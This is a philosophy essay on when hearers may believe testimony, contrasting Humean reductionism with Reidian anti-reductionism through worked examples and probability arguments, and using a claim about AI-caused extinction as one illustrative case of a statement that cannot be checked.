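# Reductionism and anti-reductionism about testimony: when may we believe what we are told, and what follows for claims about AI catastrophe?

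## What the dispute is about

The epistemology of testimony is the part of the theory of knowledge that studies when people may believe what others tell them. "Testimony" here means any spoken or written statement that someone presents to others as true, not only evidence given in court. A patient who accepts a diagnosis relies on testimony, and so does anyone who believes a newspaper report about a distant war or follows a passer-by's directions. Almost everything a person believes about history, medicine or foreign countries came from other people.

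Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what makes beliefs based on testimony reasonable. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that a hearer needs her own reasons for thinking a report reliable. Anti-reductionists, who follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe it unless something counts against it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady introduced these labels in 1973, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, though many authors write "non-reductionism" for the second view. "Reductionism" refers to the claim that whatever justification testimony gives reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer perceives that someone has said something, remembers that such statements have usually proved true, and infers that this one probably is too.

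### Two hearers

A traveller arrives in a city she has never visited and asks a man in the street where her hotel is. He tells her it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him and almost nothing about how honestly people there answer such questions, but she notices nothing odd. Versions of this case are common in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents one as a difficulty for reductionists, since many people feel that the traveller may simply believe him.

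Suppose a reader who has never thought much about artificial intelligence reads an article whose author states that advanced AI may cause human extinction. She has not heard of the author, has no training in the field, and can recall nothing that counts for or against the claim.

Both hearers have little more than someone's word. The traveller can check the directions by walking three blocks, and she loses a few minutes if they are wrong, but the reader cannot check a claim about something that has not happened. It is also less clear what the reader would be believing. The author said "may", so taking his word would give her the belief that extinction is a real possibility, without telling her how probable it is.

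### The terms

A testimonial belief is one that a hearer holds because someone said so, not because she worked it out or saw it for herself. A statement can also prompt a belief that rests on other evidence. If a man whispers hoarsely that he has lost his voice, his listener believes him because she can hear that he has. In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) separates the evidence a hearer already has for a claim from the evidence she gains because this particular speaker has asserted it. Suppose a man points a traveller towards her hotel and she can already see its sign. She can conclude that he is right, but her knowledge of the hotel supports her opinion of him, whereas in testimony proper her opinion of him would support her belief about the hotel.

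Some philosophers define testimony more narrowly. Coady proposed in 1992 that a speaker testifies only if his statement is evidence for what he says, he has the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter, and his audience needs evidence on an open question. Critics reply with the case of a man who is hopelessly unreliable about spontaneous human combustion and announces that it happens all the time. He seems to have testified, although his word is no evidence. Another reason to prefer the broad definition is that if competence were part of the meaning of the word, the traveller and the reader could not tell whether they had received testimony until they found out whether the speaker knew what he was talking about. The dispute is about whether they have to find that out.

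Justification is what makes a belief reasonable as an attempt to get at the truth. Long's *Epistemic Justification* describes a woman who hears that her husband has been in a terrible car accident and immediately believes that he is unharmed, purely because she wants it to be so. Even if the belief comforts her and happens to be true, she does not know it, because nothing connects her believing it with its being true. Justification comes in degrees, and on the ordinary view it does not guarantee truth. A traveller who follows honest but mistaken directions can have been justified in believing them. A hearer can also suspend judgment, neither accepting a claim nor rejecting it. So a reductionist can tell the reader that she is not yet justified in believing the extinction claim without telling her that it is false or that she should think it is.

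A defeater removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, Graham distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence against the belief itself, from undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its source. The traveller has a rebutting defeater if her map shows the hotel in the opposite direction. She has an undermining defeater if she has just watched the same man send two other visitors to the same hotel by contradictory routes. A defeater can itself be defeated. If she then notices that her map is thirty years old, it may no longer give her a reason to doubt him, which is why philosophers speak of "undefeated" defeaters.

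What counts as a defeater is less settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* separates a hearer's own mental states, such as a belief that the man is joking, from facts she has no means of knowing, such as his being a practical joker. A mental state can take away her justification, while a hidden fact leaves it in place but may keep a true belief from counting as knowledge. Jennifer Lackey adds normative defeaters, which are doubts or beliefs that a person ought to have, given the evidence available to her, whether or not she has them. The breadth of this last class matters because an anti-reductionist who thinks that hearers ought to have a great many doubts may permit little more than a reductionist does.

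Entitlement is a warrant for belief that the believer need not be able to state or defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares it to the right to vote, which an adult citizen has without earning it or even knowing that she has it. One motive for the idea is that small children seem to know things about their surroundings but cannot explain what supports their beliefs. Good grounds for doubt can defeat an entitlement, as they can other warrants. Tyler Burge, the best-known defender of entitlement to believe testimony, reserves "justification" for reasons a person can bring to mind, while others use the word for every kind of warrant. If "justified" is used in Burge's narrower sense, the two sides can seem to disagree when one is denying only that a belief is justified and the other is claiming only that the believer is entitled to it.

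### The two theses

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state the rival positions exactly. The names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

- **Positive Reasons** (reductionism): a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if (a) she has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and these do not in the end rest on testimony themselves, and (b) she has no undefeated defeater showing that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.
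- **Presumptive Right** (anti-reductionism): a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater of that kind.

Both views include condition (b), but they disagree about (a) and the restriction within it. A guidebook's praise for the honesty of the locals does not by itself give the traveller the required kind of positive reason, because the guidebook is testimony too. She would need a reason that leads back to her own observation, such as having found similar guidebooks accurate on earlier trips.

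Fricker, who rejects the presumptive right, describes it as a right to assume without evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. Fricker says that if the right exists, "Someone told me so" is a complete answer when a hearer is asked why she believes something. The hearer need not add that her informant is reliable or mention the presumptive right, which is part of philosophers' theory rather than her defence of the belief. Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, entitles a person to accept whatever someone presents to her as true, provided she can understand it and has no stronger reasons against it.

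In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) isolates the disagreement by imagining a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane, Washington. The hearer has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Anti-reductionists say he may reasonably believe her. Reductionists say he should suspend judgment, even though she may well be telling the truth.

Under each thesis, the same rule covers a statement about where a hotel is and a statement about human extinction, regardless of the subject or how much depends on it. Some philosophers think both sides are mistaken about this.

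### Three questions that run together

Whether people believe what they are told by default is a question for psychology. Reid thought they do. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age, but that children are in fact the most trusting of all and learn restraint from experience. Even if he was right about children, this would not show that we are entitled to believe what we are told by default. People have many habits of thought that no one would defend, and it takes a further argument to show that this one is any better.

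Whether people *may* believe what they are told by default is a question about justification, and someone can answer yes without being an anti-reductionist. Suppose the traveller has asked for directions hundreds of times in other cities and nearly always found the place she wanted. She may well be justified in trusting the next passer-by without stopping to think. But her justification rests on evidence about passers-by, so a reductionist can accept it. An anti-reductionist also claims that she would have been justified without that evidence.

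The remaining question is whether the permission rests on the hearer's evidence or on a principle special to testimony. Fricker distinguishes the presumptive right from the observation that speakers mostly tell the truth. A hearer who uses that observation as a premise is making an ordinary inductive inference, as reductionists recommend. The presumptive right is a norm that would allow a hearer to believe what she is told without that premise.

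Even if hearers almost never make such an inference, reductionism could still be true, because what justifies a belief can differ from what produced it. Robert Audi, for instance, holds that people form testimonial beliefs directly, without reasoning, but that these beliefs depend for their justification on other things the hearer believes. The hearer could cite those other beliefs in support even if they played no part in producing the testimonial belief.

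A special principle may itself depend on facts about how honest people are, so the contrast with reductionism is less sharp than it first looks. Burge thinks that his principle is based in the nature of reason and does not need support from experience. Graham also accepts a default permission, but he argues that it holds because most of what people assert in normal conditions is true. He treats this as a contingent fact and suggests several causes, including parents' concern for their children and speakers' wish for a good reputation. On his account, evidence about human honesty matters to a philosopher who wants to know whether hearers have the permission, but a hearer can have the permission without any of that evidence. Reductionism requires the hearer to have the evidence herself.

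### Common ground, and the main positions

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that many testimonial beliefs amount to knowledge, as Perrine observes in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, and Fricker treats this as a condition that any acceptable theory has to meet. Hume himself thought no kind of reasoning more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), most of the argument is about how and when people learn from what others tell them, not whether they can.

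Both sides also accept that trust can lose its justification. If the reader discovers that the writer of her article invented his credentials, both will give her the same advice. Graham concludes that examples of hearers who rightly distrust a speaker don't support reductionism. He seems to be correct, since anti-reductionists claim a default permission to believe only when the hearer has no grounds for doubt. The two theses could differ only over cases in which the hearer has neither grounds for doubt nor positive reasons to believe.

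Philosophers still disagree about where the justification for testimonial beliefs comes from and what the hearer has to contribute. The two questions are closely related, but philosophers classify the positions differently depending on which they put first. Perrine starts with the source and defines reductionism as the view that all the justification for a testimonial belief comes from perception, memory and induction. Lackey starts with the hearer and defines it as the view that positive reasons are necessary for justification and, in the absence of defeaters, sufficient. Her own view, dualism, requires the hearer to have some positive reasons and the speaker's statement to be in fact reliable. Her definitions place dualism between reductionism and non-reductionism, while Perrine's make it a moderate form of non-reductionism because testimony itself supplies part of the justification. Perrine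 argues that his classification follows the historical debate more closely, but Lackey's is more practical for someone who has just been told something and wants to know whether she may believe it. Lackey's classification gives the following positions.

| Position | What the hearer must contribute, besides having no undefeated defeater | What the traveller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Global reductionism (Hume, on the usual reading) | Reasons, not resting on testimony, to think testimony in general reliable | Evidence that most of what people say is true |
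| Local reductionism (Fricker) | Reasons, not resting on testimony, to trust this speaker on this occasion | Evidence that this man is likely to be right about the hotel |
| Anti-reductionism (Reid, Burge) | Nothing more, though some add that she must stay alert for defeaters | No grounds for doubt |
| Mixed view: a different rule for children (a later proposal of Fricker's) | Positive reasons if she is an adult; nothing more if she is a young child | The same as under local reductionism, since she is an adult |
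| Mixed view: dualism (Lackey) | Some positive reasons, enough to make trust not irrational; the speaker's statement must also be reliable | Modest evidence, and a man whose directions are in fact reliable |

Few philosophers today defend anything close to Hume's full position, and Fricker, although a reductionist, calls the prospects for global reductionism hopeless. The boundary between local reductionism and anti-reductionism is also less sharp than it looks in a table. Fricker wants hearers to monitor speakers, which means staying alert, often without conscious thought, for signs that they are insincere or mistaken. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson have replied that an anti-reductionist can ask for the same alertness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after Fricker's answer to them it is no longer obvious that the three disagree about anything beyond terminology.

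## Hume's argument from experience, and the charge of circularity

The demand for positive reasons goes back to Hume's account of why anyone believes ordinary reports, in paragraphs 3 to 8 of *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He needed that account for his argument that no report of a miracle could be an adequate foundation for a religion.

### Hume's reasoning

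Hume starts from the claim that experience is our only guide to matters of fact, though an imperfect one. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well but will sometimes be wrong. Some events have always gone together and others only usually, so a sensible person fits the strength of her belief to the past record. Hume calls a record without exceptions a "proof" and a mixed record a "probability". To weigh a mixed record, he suggests subtracting the smaller number of cases from the larger. A hundred cases for an event and fifty against it support a doubtful expectation, while a hundred for and one against support a fairly strong one.

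Hume holds that nobody ever perceives a necessary link between one thing and another. A person infers fire from smoke only because she has found the two together in the past. Hume sees no reason to make an exception for testimony. A report and the fact it describes are also two separate things, and the sentence "the hotel is three blocks away" does not guarantee that there is a hotel. He concludes that our confidence in testimony comes entirely from having observed that people tell the truth and that the facts usually match what witnesses say.

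Hume also explains why reports tend to match the facts. People have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a lie. He insists that we know this too from experience, and that without such experience we would have no confidence in what anyone told us.

If trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume says that a report gives the hearer a proof or a probability, depending on how constantly that kind of report has gone with that kind of fact. The hearer has grounds for suspicion, he says, when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, have a doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. He adds that there are many other grounds, including the strangeness of the reported event.

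Nearly everything on this list is an undermining defeater, so an anti-reductionist could accept the list too. When nothing on the list applies, Hume holds that a hearer's only support for believing a report comes from her past experience of reports.

### Rival readings of Hume

Coady and many others read Hume as a global reductionist. On this reading, the traveller can believe the man in the street because most of what people say is true, and she must have found that out for herself. Hume seems to describe how she did so when he refers to the usual conformity of facts to reports.

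Hume's remark about "kinds" of report complicates this. Coady takes him to mean that a hearer recognises a report as belonging to some type, knows from experience that reports of that type are credible, and infers that this one is too. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that Hume had something less statistical in mind. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that only our experience of the principles governing human nature assures us that people are truthful. So on Faulkner's reading, the hearer judges the speaker, and identifies the relevant kind of report from what she observes about the speaker. Faulkner imagines a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to the cathedral. The tourist may have some opinion about how often such directions are right, but he relies more on noticing that the passer-by seems to know the area, is in no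 hurry, repeats the directions and leaves with a smile.

Faulkner also finds a gap in the theory. Hume thinks that people are naturally too credulous and that experience should correct this, but he lists only features that weaken a report and none that support one, like those the tourist notices.

Other scholars depart further from the usual reading. Gelfert (2010), in *Hume on Testimony Revisited*, holds that Hume accepts indirect evidence about human nature and society in place of a first-hand record of particular speakers. *Experience and Testimony in Hume's Philosophy* (2012) argues that the experience that matters to Hume is shared experience, and that he is not a reductionist. O'Brien (2020) draws on Hume's discussion of history in the *Treatise* to argue that Hume was an anti-reductionist, and so not a "Humean" about testimony.

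Whatever Hume meant, Faulkner's version gives reductionists more evidence to use. The traveller can draw on everything she knows about how people behave, as well as her memory of past reports. But she must have gained that knowledge without relying on what people told her.

### Coady's objections

In *Testimony* (1992) Coady accuses Hume of sliding between two meanings of "experience", a person's own observations and those of people in general. Hume writes that no one has observed a dead man come back to life in any age or country. He cannot have checked this himself, so he must be relying on other people's reports. A hearer who counts other people's observations in this way is using testimony to show that testimony is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a hearer who relies on Bill to confirm what Alice said and on Carly to confirm that Bill is truthful.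 To confirm that Carly is truthful, the hearer has to go back to Alice or Bill, or find a fourth person about whom the same question arises. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, calls Hume his favourite philosopher but concedes that Coady is right on this point.

A hearer could avoid the circularity by counting as evidence only what she has observed herself. Coady replies that this would leave her with far too little evidence. Most people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood, and nobody has personally inspected much of the world's geography or a fair sample of their country's laws.

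To get a rough idea of how much one person could check, suppose the traveller spends an ordinary day at home before her trip and hears or reads 150 statements. The figures are invented, but probably not unfair to Hume.

| What the statements are about | Heard or read | Checked by her |
|---|---|---|
| Her surroundings (the milk has run out, the lift is broken) | 40 | 12 |
| The lives of people she knows | 30 | 2 |
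| Current events elsewhere | 60 | 0 |
| History, science and medicine | 20 | 0 |

She checks 14 statements a day, or about 5,100 a year. Some of these checks depend on testimony. If someone says that the chemist opens at nine, she tests this with a clock that another person set and a sign that another person painted. But even if she discards half the checks for this reason, she has more than 2,500 left from a single year. *Testimony as a Natural Kind* (Michaelian 2008) states Coady's objection as one about numbers: each of us has compared too few reports with the facts to support any general conclusion. That seems wrong, or at least not the main difficulty, since pollsters draw conclusions about whole countries from smaller samples. The trouble is that pollsters try to choose a representative sample, while nearly all her checks concern milk and lifts. More than half of what she was told that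 day belongs to categories in which she checked nothing.

Perhaps she should keep a separate record for each kind of report. This would also answer Fricker's complaint that testimony is too varied for its overall reliability to mean much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. Coady doubts that sorting would help. If she sorts reports by speaker, she might put doctors in one group, but she usually knows that someone is a doctor only because other people have said so. If she sorts by content, each report will fall into several groups. A report that a river in Peru carries a disease is medical, geographical and about Peru. Her record might be excellent for medical reports, poor for geographical ones and blank for Peru.

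Lipton finds the point about content less convincing. Any observation falls under many descriptions, and people still learn from experience, though philosophers have had great difficulty saying how. Coady does not show that the problem is worse for testimony. His point about speakers is more serious, because the traveller needs testimony to find out which speakers are doctors, and this brings back the circularity.

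Lipton also considers a defence of Hume. The traveller first checks her friends' reports against what she sees. If they prove reliable, she trusts their judgment about whom else to believe, and then the judgment of the people they trust, so all her trust rests ultimately on her own observations. Lipton suspects that this would not work, because a few direct checks would have to support trust in an enormous number of strangers. The step from trusting what her friends report seeing to trusting their judgment looks especially weak. A friend who is always right about whether a shop is open may believe any rumour about politics, and the traveller can discover this only where she can check the rumours herself.

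Another defence appeals to human nature, as Faulkner's Hume does. People who say false things risk their reputations, so hearers can expect most people to avoid saying them, and experts have particularly large reputations to lose. Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, observes that the same dilemma applies to the traveller's knowledge of human nature. Either she learned some of it from others, which makes the defence circular, or she is generalising from the few people she has watched.

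### Shogenji's reply to the circularity charge

Shogenji nevertheless thinks global reductionism can succeed. He limits the hearer's evidence to her own perceptions and memories, but lets her use any sound rule of inference. He asks whether this evidence could justify her trust, and does not require her to have gone through the reasoning.

He suggests that she can test reports indirectly. If someone reports heavy rain, she should expect travellers to arrive late and baseball games to be called off, and she can observe these things without going to see the rain. His main example is a report of snow in Maine. She is not in Maine, but she can look at the roof of a train that has come from there. Let C be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, T the fact that someone has reported snow in Maine, and N her own observation of snow on the train. P(N | T) is the probability of N given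 T. The argument runs as follows.

1. If testimony is credible, the report gives her more reason to expect snow on the train. So P(N | C and T) is greater than P(N | T).
2. It follows by the rules of probability that P(C | N and T) is greater than P(C | T). In other words, when she sees the snow, it becomes more probable that testimony is credible.
3. A critic will object that she expects snow only because she believes that the train came from Maine. She believes this because people have told her that southbound trains usually do. She therefore seems to have assumed C in order to test it.
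4. Shogenji replies by removing C from her background beliefs. She keeps the fact that people have *said* this about southbound trains, which she knows because she heard them. She does not assume that it is true. Call this background B.
5. C still makes the snow more probable. If people generally speak the truth, then the weather report and the remark about the trains are both likely to be true, and she should expect a white roof. Without C she has no good reason to expect one. So P(N | C, T and B) is greater than P(N | T and B), and it follows that P(C | N, T and B) is greater than P(C | T and B).

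She does not take anyone's word for anything at any point. In the earlier example, she does not need to trust Bill to check Alice. She can work out what she would see if both were telling the truth, and then look for it.

Suppose she initially gives C a probability of 0.5, and thinks that snow on the roof has a probability of 0.6 if C is true and 0.3 if it is false. When she sees the snow, the probability of C rises to 0.67. A bare roof would have lowered it to 0.36, so the test could have counted against C. After ten independent successes of the same strength, the probability would be above 0.999.

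Shogenji adds that people constantly run such tests without meaning to. When someone catches a train or takes a pill, her expectations depend partly on what others have told her, and each time they are met, C gains a little support. He calls this "tacit confirmation", a term from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. He also argues that learning a language provides the same sort of evidence, since a child can work out what people's words mean only if what they say mostly fits what she sees.

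This seems to answer the charge of circularity. Coady assumed that a hearer who uses testimony must already trust it, but Shogenji shows that she can treat what people say as data without trusting it. It is less clear that he answers the charge of scarcity. He proves that each success raises the probability of C, but he only asserts that the total effect is large enough to justify trust.

That might be doubted because there is a rival hypothesis, L, on which people speak carefully about matters whose effects their hearers will notice, and carelessly about everything else. L predicts snow on the roof just as well as C does, so no number of successes like this one can favour C over L. Suppose the traveller starts with a probability of 0.4 for C, 0.4 for L and 0.2 for the possibility that people are unreliable about everything. Her successes can raise the probability of C towards 0.5, but no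 further.

If Hume is right that people tell the truth partly because they would be ashamed to be caught lying, we should expect them to take less care when nobody is likely to catch them, so L is worth taking seriously. But speakers often don't know what a particular hearer will be able to check, and C is the simpler hypothesis, so the traveller might reasonably give L a probability much lower than 0.4 initially. Her confidence in C would then depend on that initial judgment as well as on her record of successes.

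Shogenji's method extends her evidence well beyond what she can check directly. A report of a strike abroad leads her to expect that her parcel will be late, and a doctor's account of an infection leads her to expect that certain pills will cure it. So the zeros in the last two rows of the table overstate her ignorance. But Coady's objection about limited checking still holds for statements that give her very little to look for. Whether a historian is right about a minor Roman battle will make no difference to anything she sees, and for now the same is true of whether a writer is right that AI may cause human extinction.

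Michaelian tries to answer the objection differently, developing a suggestion by Frederick Schmitt. A few cases are sometimes enough for a sound generalisation. A chemist can state a metal's melting point after melting two or three samples, because the melting point depends on what the metal is. If testimony were similarly a "natural kind", with an underlying mechanism that makes reports usually true, a small sample of true reports might also be enough. Michaelian proposes that the mechanism is an evolved disposition to be honest.

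Michaelian says that the proposal is available only to externalists, who hold that a reliable method can justify a belief even if the believer cannot tell that the method is reliable. He also limits it to reports of what someone claims to have observed, and accepts that people are not disposed to honesty on every topic. A prediction of human extinction is not a report of an observation, so the argument would not cover it.

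### Trust as an inference to the best explanation

Lipton thinks that Hume's difficulties come partly from his narrow idea of induction, in which we expect more of whatever we have already observed. Scientists regularly infer things that nobody has observed or could observe, because those things would best explain the data. Lipton suggests that hearers similarly infer that a statement is true when its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes an earlier version by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which the hearer infers first that the speaker believes what he says (sincerity), and then that he believes it because he witnessed it (competence).

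The traveller can reason this way even though she has no record of the man's past statements. He might be joking, or guessing because he is embarrassed to admit that he doesn't know. But if he answered at once, pointed down the road and had nothing to gain by misleading her, the best explanation for his answer is probably that he knows where the hotel is.

Critics object that hearers don't usually reason about speakers; they hear a statement and believe it. Lipton answers with the example of a passenger who asks a railway clerk the price of a return to Sheffield. The clerk says thirty-six pounds, and she believes him immediately. But she would not have believed thirty-six pence or thirty-six thousand pounds, so she must have been assessing what he said without noticing. The philosopher Rudy Hiller has also argued that the objection relies on too simple a picture of inference.

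Lipton's account makes better sense of Hume's grounds for suspicion than Hume's own theory does. The historian Steven Shapin found that nearly every rule for judging witnesses has an opposite that seems just as sensible. Agreement between witnesses is reassuring, but it can also be a sign of collusion. A witness who hesitates may be making things up or taking care to get them right. A hearer who knows only that hesitation is suspicious cannot tell these cases apart, but she may be able to if she asks why this witness is hesitating.

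Coady had already objected to this approach because it is often unclear what makes one explanation better than another. Lipton agrees, but thinks this is true of explanations in general and not a special problem for testimony. Lipton also sees a danger that his account is trivial, because if the "best" explanation just means the likeliest one, the account comes close to telling hearers to trust the trustworthy.

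Coady's other objection is that the hearer needs testimony to judge the explanations. The traveller assumes that people know their own neighbourhoods and that hotels don't often move, and she probably learned some of this from others. Lipton accepts the point and separates two projects. A "premise-reduction" would justify every testimonial belief from premises that owe nothing to testimony, and he thinks this is probably impossible and not worth wanting. He defends a "rule-reduction", which would show only that people assess testimony by the same rules of inference they apply to other evidence.

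This is a large concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Lipton as a reductionist, but his view does not fit its definition of reductionism, which requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony. On his view, the traveller still needs positive reasons, but they can include what she read in a guidebook. The best-explanation defence therefore keeps Hume's idea that trusting testimony is ordinary reasoning from evidence, but drops the idea that each person could gather that evidence alone.

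Combining it with Shogenji's argument might recover some of what Lipton gives up. A hearer could treat everything she has been told or has seen as data, and ask what would best explain how well it all fits together. The general truthfulness of testimony is a good candidate. But the fit is evidence only to the extent that her informants could have disagreed. If they all got their opinion from the same person, their agreement is very weak evidence.

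### Giving up the global claim

Many reductionists, Fricker among them, have given up the claim about testimony in general and defend only the local version. In her later chapter *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Receipt of Testimony*, Fricker argues that a hearer forms a small psychological theory of the speaker by inference to the best explanation, and accepts his statement only if the theory implies that he is expressing something he knows. The social norm against asserting what one does not know helps the hearer. She can learn about this norm first-hand, because she will have seen people criticised for breaking it since childhood.

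The local version is easiest to defend for people you know well. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who says he has a new puppy. You can go to his house and see it, and after a few such visits you have a record of his truthfulness that depends on nobody else's word and requires no opinion about testimony in general.

The general question comes back with strangers. The traveller has never met the man in the street, so any reason she has to trust him must come from what she knows about people like him. Shogenji's method can help her here, because she has often followed directions and seen where they led. She is worse off with an expert whose subject she cannot observe, because she has no record of successes in that subject and may know that he is an expert only because others say so.

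## Arguments for a default right to believe

If Hume's critics are right, most hearers lack the evidence that reductionists require. But a reductionist could accept this and conclude that people ought to suspend judgment far more often than they do. So a defender of the presumptive right needs an argument for it as well as objections to Hume. Reid looked for one in human nature. Modern anti-reductionists tend to look elsewhere. Faulkner's *Précis of "Knowledge on Trust"* (2012) describes them as appealing to the rationality of speakers and to what understanding involves. Coady's argument starts from understanding and Burge's from rationality.

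### Reid's two principles

Reid sets out his view in chapter 6, section 24 of his *Inquiry* (1764), reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. He begins by asking why a child expects people to go on using words as they have in the past. She has learned from experience how they have used a word so far, but they are free to use it differently in future. They have not promised otherwise, and even if they had, she could rely on the promise only if she already took them to be using its words in the usual sense. Reid concludes that her expectation is part of how human beings are made, and does not come from experience or reasoning.

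Reid thinks that God gave people two matching dispositions. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one really thinks. It operates even in the greatest liars: "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". He compares telling the truth to eating, which people do from appetite, and lying to taking a nauseating medicine, which they do only to get something they cannot get otherwise. The principle of credulity is a readiness in hearers "to confide in the veracity of others" and believe them. Children have it without limit until they first meet deceit, and adults keep much of it.

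Reid argues that moral and prudential reasons are not enough to explain why people tell the truth, so a special principle is needed. He says that children always tell the truth before they are old enough to understand such reasons, and that he finds no such motive when he examines his own everyday remarks. Few parents would accept the claim about children, and a person can act from a motive without noticing it. But the argument for credulity, which matters more here, does not depend on either claim.

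It asks what hearers would be like without the disposition.

1. Suppose that hearers had no natural leaning towards belief. They would then believe a statement only when they had found evidence that it was true.
2. Most people could not find reasons for believing a thousandth part of what others tell them.
3. People with the most experience would find the most reasons. So experienced adults would be the most trusting, those who knew little of life would be less so, and children would believe nothing and could not be taught.
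4. In fact the reverse is true. Trust is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it.
5. So "the balance of human judgment is by nature inclined to the side of belief".

Step 4 is an empirical claim, which psychologists have since tested on children. Even if it is true, Hume could have accepted the conclusion, since he also thought people were naturally credulous. Reid needs a further premise to get from a disposition to believe what we are told to a right to believe it.

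One such premise is theological. Derek Brookes, in the introduction to his edition of Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1997), traces it to Reid's student years in Aberdeen, where his teacher George Turnbull held that our cognitive processes exist, among other purposes, to give us true beliefs. If God designed credulity for that purpose, it is probably a good guide to the truth. A reader who does not believe God designed it will need another reason to think it reliable.

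Reid has another argument that does not depend on God. Hume's account of testimony relies on induction, the expectation that the future will resemble the past. Reid agrees with Hume that no reasoning supports this expectation. He calls it an instinct, as he does credulity, because children have it as soon as they know that fire burns. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to rely on that instinct cannot reject credulity merely for being an instinct. Brookes describes a similar reply to philosophers who want to prove by reasoning that the senses are reliable. The reply is that these philosophers trust reason without first proving it reliable, and that giving reason alone this privilege would be "rationalistic imperialism".

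Reid develops this point by comparing testimony with perception. In perception, he says, sensations are signs, and the mind passes from the sign to a belief about the thing without reasoning. Some of these connections are innate, but people learn most of them, as a sailor learns to recognise a five-hundred-ton ship at a glance. The signs people use to communicate work similarly. People understand an angry face without being taught but must learn what words mean. Once they have, they go straight from the words to the belief. The traveller who hears that her hotel is three blocks away therefore forms her belief in much the same way as if she saw its sign.

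It is less clear which side of the comparison is meant to support the other. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (1985) presents Reid as defending the senses by analogy with testimony, arguing that we should trust our senses unless we have reason not to, because we should trust what people tell us on the same terms. A reductionist who doubts that we should trust people by default has no reason to accept this argument. She might be more impressed by the reverse argument, from trust in her own eyes to a similar trust in speakers. But speakers, unlike the senses, can have a motive to mislead, and Reid himself points out earlier in the chapter that as people grow up, the regularity of nature strengthens their trust in their senses, while their experience of deceit weakens their trust in one another.

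*Refining Reid's principle of credulity* develops this part of his view by treating credulity as a rule, "accept others' assertions", which people learn to override in particular circumstances. They do not all learn the same exceptions, so two adults can respond differently to the same report. On this reading, whether an adult believes a stranger depends heavily on her experience, which brings Reid closer to Hume than the contrast between them suggests.

 

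Reid says that the character, number and disinterestedness of witnesses, and the impossibility of collusion between them, can make testimony irresistible, and that compared with this "its native and intrinsic authority is very inconsiderable". So he does not hold that a stranger's bare word settles the matter. His argument from instinct shows that credulity is no worse off than induction in lacking a proof, but not that it is as reliable as induction. Reid does not seem to have thought that it was.

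### Coady's argument from language

Coady tries to show that testimony could not be generally unreliable. Lipton classes this as a transcendental argument, which starts from something we plainly have, in this case a public language, and works back to what makes it possible. If the argument succeeds, default trust is more than an instinct, because people who generally trust speakers cannot go badly wrong.

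Coady draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined an interpreter trying to understand an unknown language using only what its speakers say and do. Suppose they sometimes say "amer". She can discover that the word means "bitter" only if they tend to say it when they taste things that she also finds bitter. If they said it at random, she would have no reason to think it meant anything. Coady imagines a community of Martians whose apparent reports have no connection with the facts, and doubts that we could have any grounds for calling their noises reports.

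1. A sound is testimony only if it has a meaning that other people can learn.
2. They can learn its meaning only by finding a regular connection between the sound and the circumstances in which speakers make it.
3. If most of what people said were false, there would be no such connection.
4. So wherever there is testimony, most of it is true.

Hume thought that we learn from experience whether people are truthful, which implies that we might have found that they are not. Coady thinks that possibility makes no sense. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* reports, and rejects, his further charge that Hume's first-person approach undermines the possibility of communication.

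Shogenji agrees that an interpreter has to assume in some sense that speakers are credible, and even that testimony without general credibility is unintelligible. But he argues that "assume" is ambiguous. It can mean presuming something, which is taking it to be true until we find evidence against it, or adopting it as a hypothesis, which is working out what we would observe if it were true and then checking. In his view, an interpreter only needs to adopt the credibility of speakers as a hypothesis.

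The test works like the one with the snow on the train. Let C again be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, I the hypothesis that "amer" means "bitter", and O the observation that a speaker says "amer" while tasting something the learner finds bitter. I and C together give the learner reason to expect O, but I alone does not, because the speakers might use the word falsely. So observing O makes the conjunction of I and C more probable: P(I and C | O and B) is greater than P(I and C | B), where B is again her background beliefs without C.

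Suppose she initially gives C a probability of 0.5 and I a probability of 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability of both is then 0.1. If O has a probability of 0.9 when both are true and 0.2 otherwise, one such observation raises the probability of both to 0.33, and three independent ones raise it to 0.91. After those three, the probability of C, whether or not I is true, has risen from 0.5 to 0.95. She has learned what a word means and gained evidence that people tell the truth, without assuming either at the start.

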